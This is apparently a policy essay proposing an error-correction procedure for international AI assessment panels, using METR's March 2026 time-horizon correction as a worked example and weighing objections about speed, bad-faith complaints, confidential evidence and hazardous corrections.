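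Whether an assessment needs correcting can depend on its exact wording. In the reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four growth curves fitted METR's data equally well but gave different forecasts. The time horizon would reach 125 years between June 2031 and October 2033 on the curve for steady exponential growth, and between July 2028 and March 2032 on one for accelerating growth. A panel that had written that the data rule out anything faster than exponential growth should therefore publish an erratum, while one that had written that the data are consistent with exponential growth would have nothing to correct.

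### Who decides

The BMJ and the National Academies both sent complaints straight to outsiders, whereas the IPCC first asks the people who wrote the disputed text. An AI panel could give its authors a short time to accept or deny an error, since their knowledge is useful. If they denied it, the claim would go to two or three outside judges, without the IPCC's Initial Review Group or its search for agreement between the authors and the Bureau.

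Independent judges may be hard to find. Bengio leads both assessments, and Oweke counts four of the UN panel's 40 members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a stricter rule in a University of Oxford design, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. It would have barred people with current ties to industry or government from the panel's core committee of 15 to 20 experts, but admitted former employees. The same rule would suit judges, because former employees know how companies test their models.

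Morse and her co-authors also proposed letting a council of 40 governments amend the annual report by a two-thirds vote, or add footnotes recording their dissent. They meant this to be faster than consensus. A vote is the wrong way to settle an error, because it can't make a misquoted figure correct. The dissenting footnote is more useful. Under the IPCC's protocol, authors who refuse to concede can reduce an erratum to a Contested Erratum. If an AI panel's judges could rule on errors without the authors' consent, the authors could still record their objection in a footnote.

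*Submission to the United Nations* (Dignum, Dignum and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, proposed a scientific advisory board to oversee the panel and review its work. Such a board could appoint the judges. Neither this proposal nor the Oxford one includes a procedure for errors found after publication, and both are untested because the UN built a different panel.

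### Eight months is too long

The IPCC's process for handling disputed claims takes about eight months if everyone meets the deadlines. The United Nations panel reports that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. In eight months, that length would grow by a factor of about 2.2 at the slower pace and 4 at the faster one.

| Time to a ruling | Growth if lengths double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
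|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.05 times | 1.08 times |
| 1 month | 1.10 times | 1.19 times |
| 3 months (the IPCC's 2010 draft) | 1.35 times | 1.68 times |
| 8 months (the adopted protocol) | 2.2 times | 4 times |

Suppose a panel reports that the best AI systems can complete two-hour tasks when the right figure is 1.6 hours, and its judges rule eight months later that the figure was wrong. By then, the best systems can complete tasks of 3.5 to 6.4 hours. They would have reached two hours after 1.3 months at the faster pace of progress and 2.3 months at the slower one.

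Two kinds of statement do not age in this way. An incorrect measurement of a named model is just as wrong eight months later, and researchers use such measurements to fit trends. An error in a growth rate makes forecasts more inaccurate the further ahead they look. If a panel reported a doubling time of four months when the true one was seven, its forecast would be 2.4 times too high after one year and about six times too high after two. A panel short of staff should therefore check claims about rates first.

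There are three ways to deal with the delay, and they work best together:

- **Shorter deadlines.** The authors could have two weeks to reply and the judges another two weeks. That seems feasible when the data and code are public, as METR's are, but a dispute about whether a model helps people make weapons might need longer.
- **Provisional notices.** Within a few days, staff could mark a figure as under review. A false complaint could then cast doubt on a true sentence, so they should do this only if the source has announced a correction or if the printed figure does not match its source.
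- **Separate routes.** An outdated statement needs no judges. Staff can add the date of the evidence and a link to the newer figure, and leave the old text in place. Only a claim of avoidable error would go to the authors and judges.

No assessment panel is known to have worked to a one-month limit. The BMJ took almost 13 months with two outside experts, and METR took 17 days to explain a mistake it had already admitted.

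The UN panel's planned thematic briefs would be a good place to update outdated statements. But Oweke points out that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, so a brief could update one figure and introduce a mistake in another. The error procedure would have to cover the briefs too. Morse and her co-authors suggested publishing quick reports first as preliminary drafts and making them final after the expert committee had considered them. Outsiders could look for mistakes in the meantime. The IPCC made most of its corrections to the 2021 physical science report at a similar stage, before the final version.

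### What a notice contains and who receives it

METR's one-line notice in March left out the direction of the change, which others then reported backwards. An AI panel should quote the sentence that was wrong, as the BMJ did, and give the size and direction of the change, its cause, and any conclusion that depends on the figure.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed correction rules for AI data. It describes a shared database of more than 200,000 AI test results. Nobody can edit an accepted record, because other researchers may have used it. To correct a small fault, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. If a record came from faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a brief reason.

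When both sides have a valid method, the maintainers do not choose between them. For example, one language model scored 63.7 on a knowledge test with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another, and the database keeps both scores and names the software used for each. If people contest a record, the maintainers can flag it as disputed and link to the argument. Batzner and colleagues present the rules on corrections as a proposal, since no dispute had yet arisen. A panel could adopt the links and flags, but it would have to do more than mark a number as disputed, because an official needs to know which number to use.

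| Procedure | Who decides | Speed | What happens to the old text | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC protocol | Panel officers and authors, with outsiders as a last resort | About 8 months if disputed | Stays, with an erratum | In use since 2011 |
| Morse and colleagues | Expert committee; governments can amend by a two-thirds vote | New reports every six months | No rule for errors | No |
| Dignum and colleagues | Panel, with an advisory board for oversight | Briefings when needed | No rule for errors | No |
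| Batzner and colleagues | Database maintainers | No deadline | Stays, with a flag or pointer | Rules written, no dispute yet |
| One-month route | Authors, then outside judges | About 1 month | Stays, with a dated notice | No |

A notice on the panel's own website reaches few of the people who have already used the figure. The IPCC's Co-chairs must check whether an erratum affects the panel's own summaries, but nobody has to check whether it affects work outside the IPCC. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 212 of 397 retracted scientific papers (53%) were cited a year or more after retraction. The citation index flagged 392 of the 397 as retracted, so the warning was usually available to anyone who looked there.

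Gracia also tested five language models on corrected passages of European law. Given the original and corrected wording without labels, the models picked the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each version had its date and a label identifying the correction, the four larger models picked the corrected one at least 99% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and judging in the study. Still, the result suggests that a panel could easily help protect readers who ask a chatbot about its report by putting each figure's date and status beside it, in a form that software can read.

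To know whom to notify of a correction, a panel needs a register of the measurements it has used, with the source, version and date of each, and a list of organisations that have asked for notices. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* recommends a neutral centre through which the AI industry would quickly share information about risks. The centre could also send correction notices, though the workshop did not propose it for that purpose.

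### METR's correction as a worked example

Suppose that both AI panels had such a procedure on 3 March 2026, when METR removed the penalty from its calculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had been out for a month. Its staff would search their register for METR and find four passages to flag:

- the opening claim that agents can reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks
- the figures of just over two hours and 25 minutes for 50% and 80% success
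- the chart of 80% horizons
- the projection that AI systems will complete software projects lasting several days by the end of the decade

They would tell Bengio, the writers of the two sections on capabilities and everyone on the list for notices. That list should include governments that republish the findings. Australia's industry department, for example, has its own web page on the report, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which it updated in June 2026. Epoch AI takes its figures directly from METR and would only need to refresh them. The panel could also write to newspapers such as the Irish Examiner, whose *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeated the seven-month doubling time and the projections, but an editor would have little reason to reopen an article over a small change.

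The UN panel first met on the day of METR's correction, so it had nothing to correct. Its task would have been to check METR's figures before it published in July. The reference list of its preliminary report includes METR's March 2025 announcement and a later conference version of the same paper, but not METR's results page. Staff with a register would have asked METR whether the fix changed the range of four to seven months. The lower end needed checking most, because METR's January estimate of recent growth still included the penalty.

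On 3 March the Safety Report's staff could have posted a provisional notice that METR had corrected its method and that new figures would follow. No judges would have been needed, since METR admitted the mistake. The final notice could have come out on 20 March with Barry's explanation, but it would have been easy to get wrong.

The correction shortened 50% horizons, so a notice about the penalty alone would have told officials that "just over two hours" was too long. But METR's new task set of January had raised the figure for GPT-5, apparently the model in question, to 214 minutes. Even after the largest cut that METR reported, 20%, it would be 171 minutes, which is longer than the printed figure. The notice would therefore have needed two entries, one for the error and one for the newer evidence:

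> **Correction, 20 March 2026.** In the report, the longest software tasks that leading AI systems complete half the time take just over two hours. METR has since fixed an error in the calculation, which lowered its estimates at 50% success for recent models by up to 20% and generally raised those at 80% success. The statement about half-hour coding tasks stands. **Update, 20 March 2026.** METR now uses a larger set of tasks, on which the model behind the two-hour figure reaches roughly three to three and a half hours. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, reaches about 12 hours.

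A critic might then have objected that METR should not count its public tasks, which raise the 12-hour figure. The staff could have rejected the objection in a sentence, because including those tasks is defensible.

### Objections

**Bad-faith claims could overwhelm the panel.** Language models make it easy to write hundreds of plausible complaints. The panel can require each claimant to quote the passage and the source that contradicts it, and its staff can merge duplicates. PBL received 40 submissions in a month. At an hour each, those would take one working week, which a small secretariat could manage, but 4,000 would take 100 working weeks.

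Software could then do the first sorting. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker for published AI papers in which one language model looks for objective mistakes, such as miscalculations and contradictions, and a second removes false alarms and flags the mistakes that might change a result. There is no evidence yet of how well it would sort complaints about an assessment. A person should still sign each rejection, because the checker runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 and OpenAI should not in effect be ruling on complaints about its own models.

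**Opponents will use corrections to attack assessments.** A provisional notice would give them a headline before anyone had judged the claim, so there is good reason to use such notices sparingly. But denying errors also does harm. In the experiments on trust, readers rated scientists lower for insisting they were right, though those scientists were fictional and had no organised opponents. A notice is harder to misuse if it states the size of the error and what still stands.

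The hardest objection to answer is that the companies under assessment hold the evidence. According to the United Nations, developers largely design their own safety tests, and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share. An outsider who suspects that a figure is wrong may have no way to show it. Even METR, which publishes its results and code, has released the instructions and solutions for only 34 of its 228 tasks.

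Judges could look at confidential evidence and publish only their ruling. If a company refused to show them the evidence behind a statement in the panel's report, they could not call the statement false, but they could attribute it to the company with "the developer reports" and lower the stated confidence. Companies might respond by giving the panel less information in the first place, though nobody has tested this.

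**Some corrections are too dangerous to publish in full.** The IPCC's procedure offers no precedent for handling them. If a report had understated how much a model helps with one step in making a pathogen, a full correction would draw attention to that step. The panel could give the details to governments in confidence and tell the public only that the passage has changed. Writers could also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing mistake, so the outside judges should decide what to withhold and set a date to reconsider. The UN panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, which removes some of these cases, but civilian research on biology and computer security raises the same problem.

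**Corrections would add to volunteers' work.** The UN panel's members live in many countries, mostly meet online, and already write a report every year, so staff would have to do most of the checking and send authors only the claims that pass. If the authors missed their two-week deadline, the judges could proceed without them. The IPCC's author teams disband after each report, but the UN panel is a standing body, so someone will usually be at work when a claim arrives.

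Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the cost. A panel could start with the address, the log and the register, and appoint judges only when a dispute first needs them. It should agree beforehand how to choose them, because otherwise it would appear to be picking judges to get the verdict it wants.
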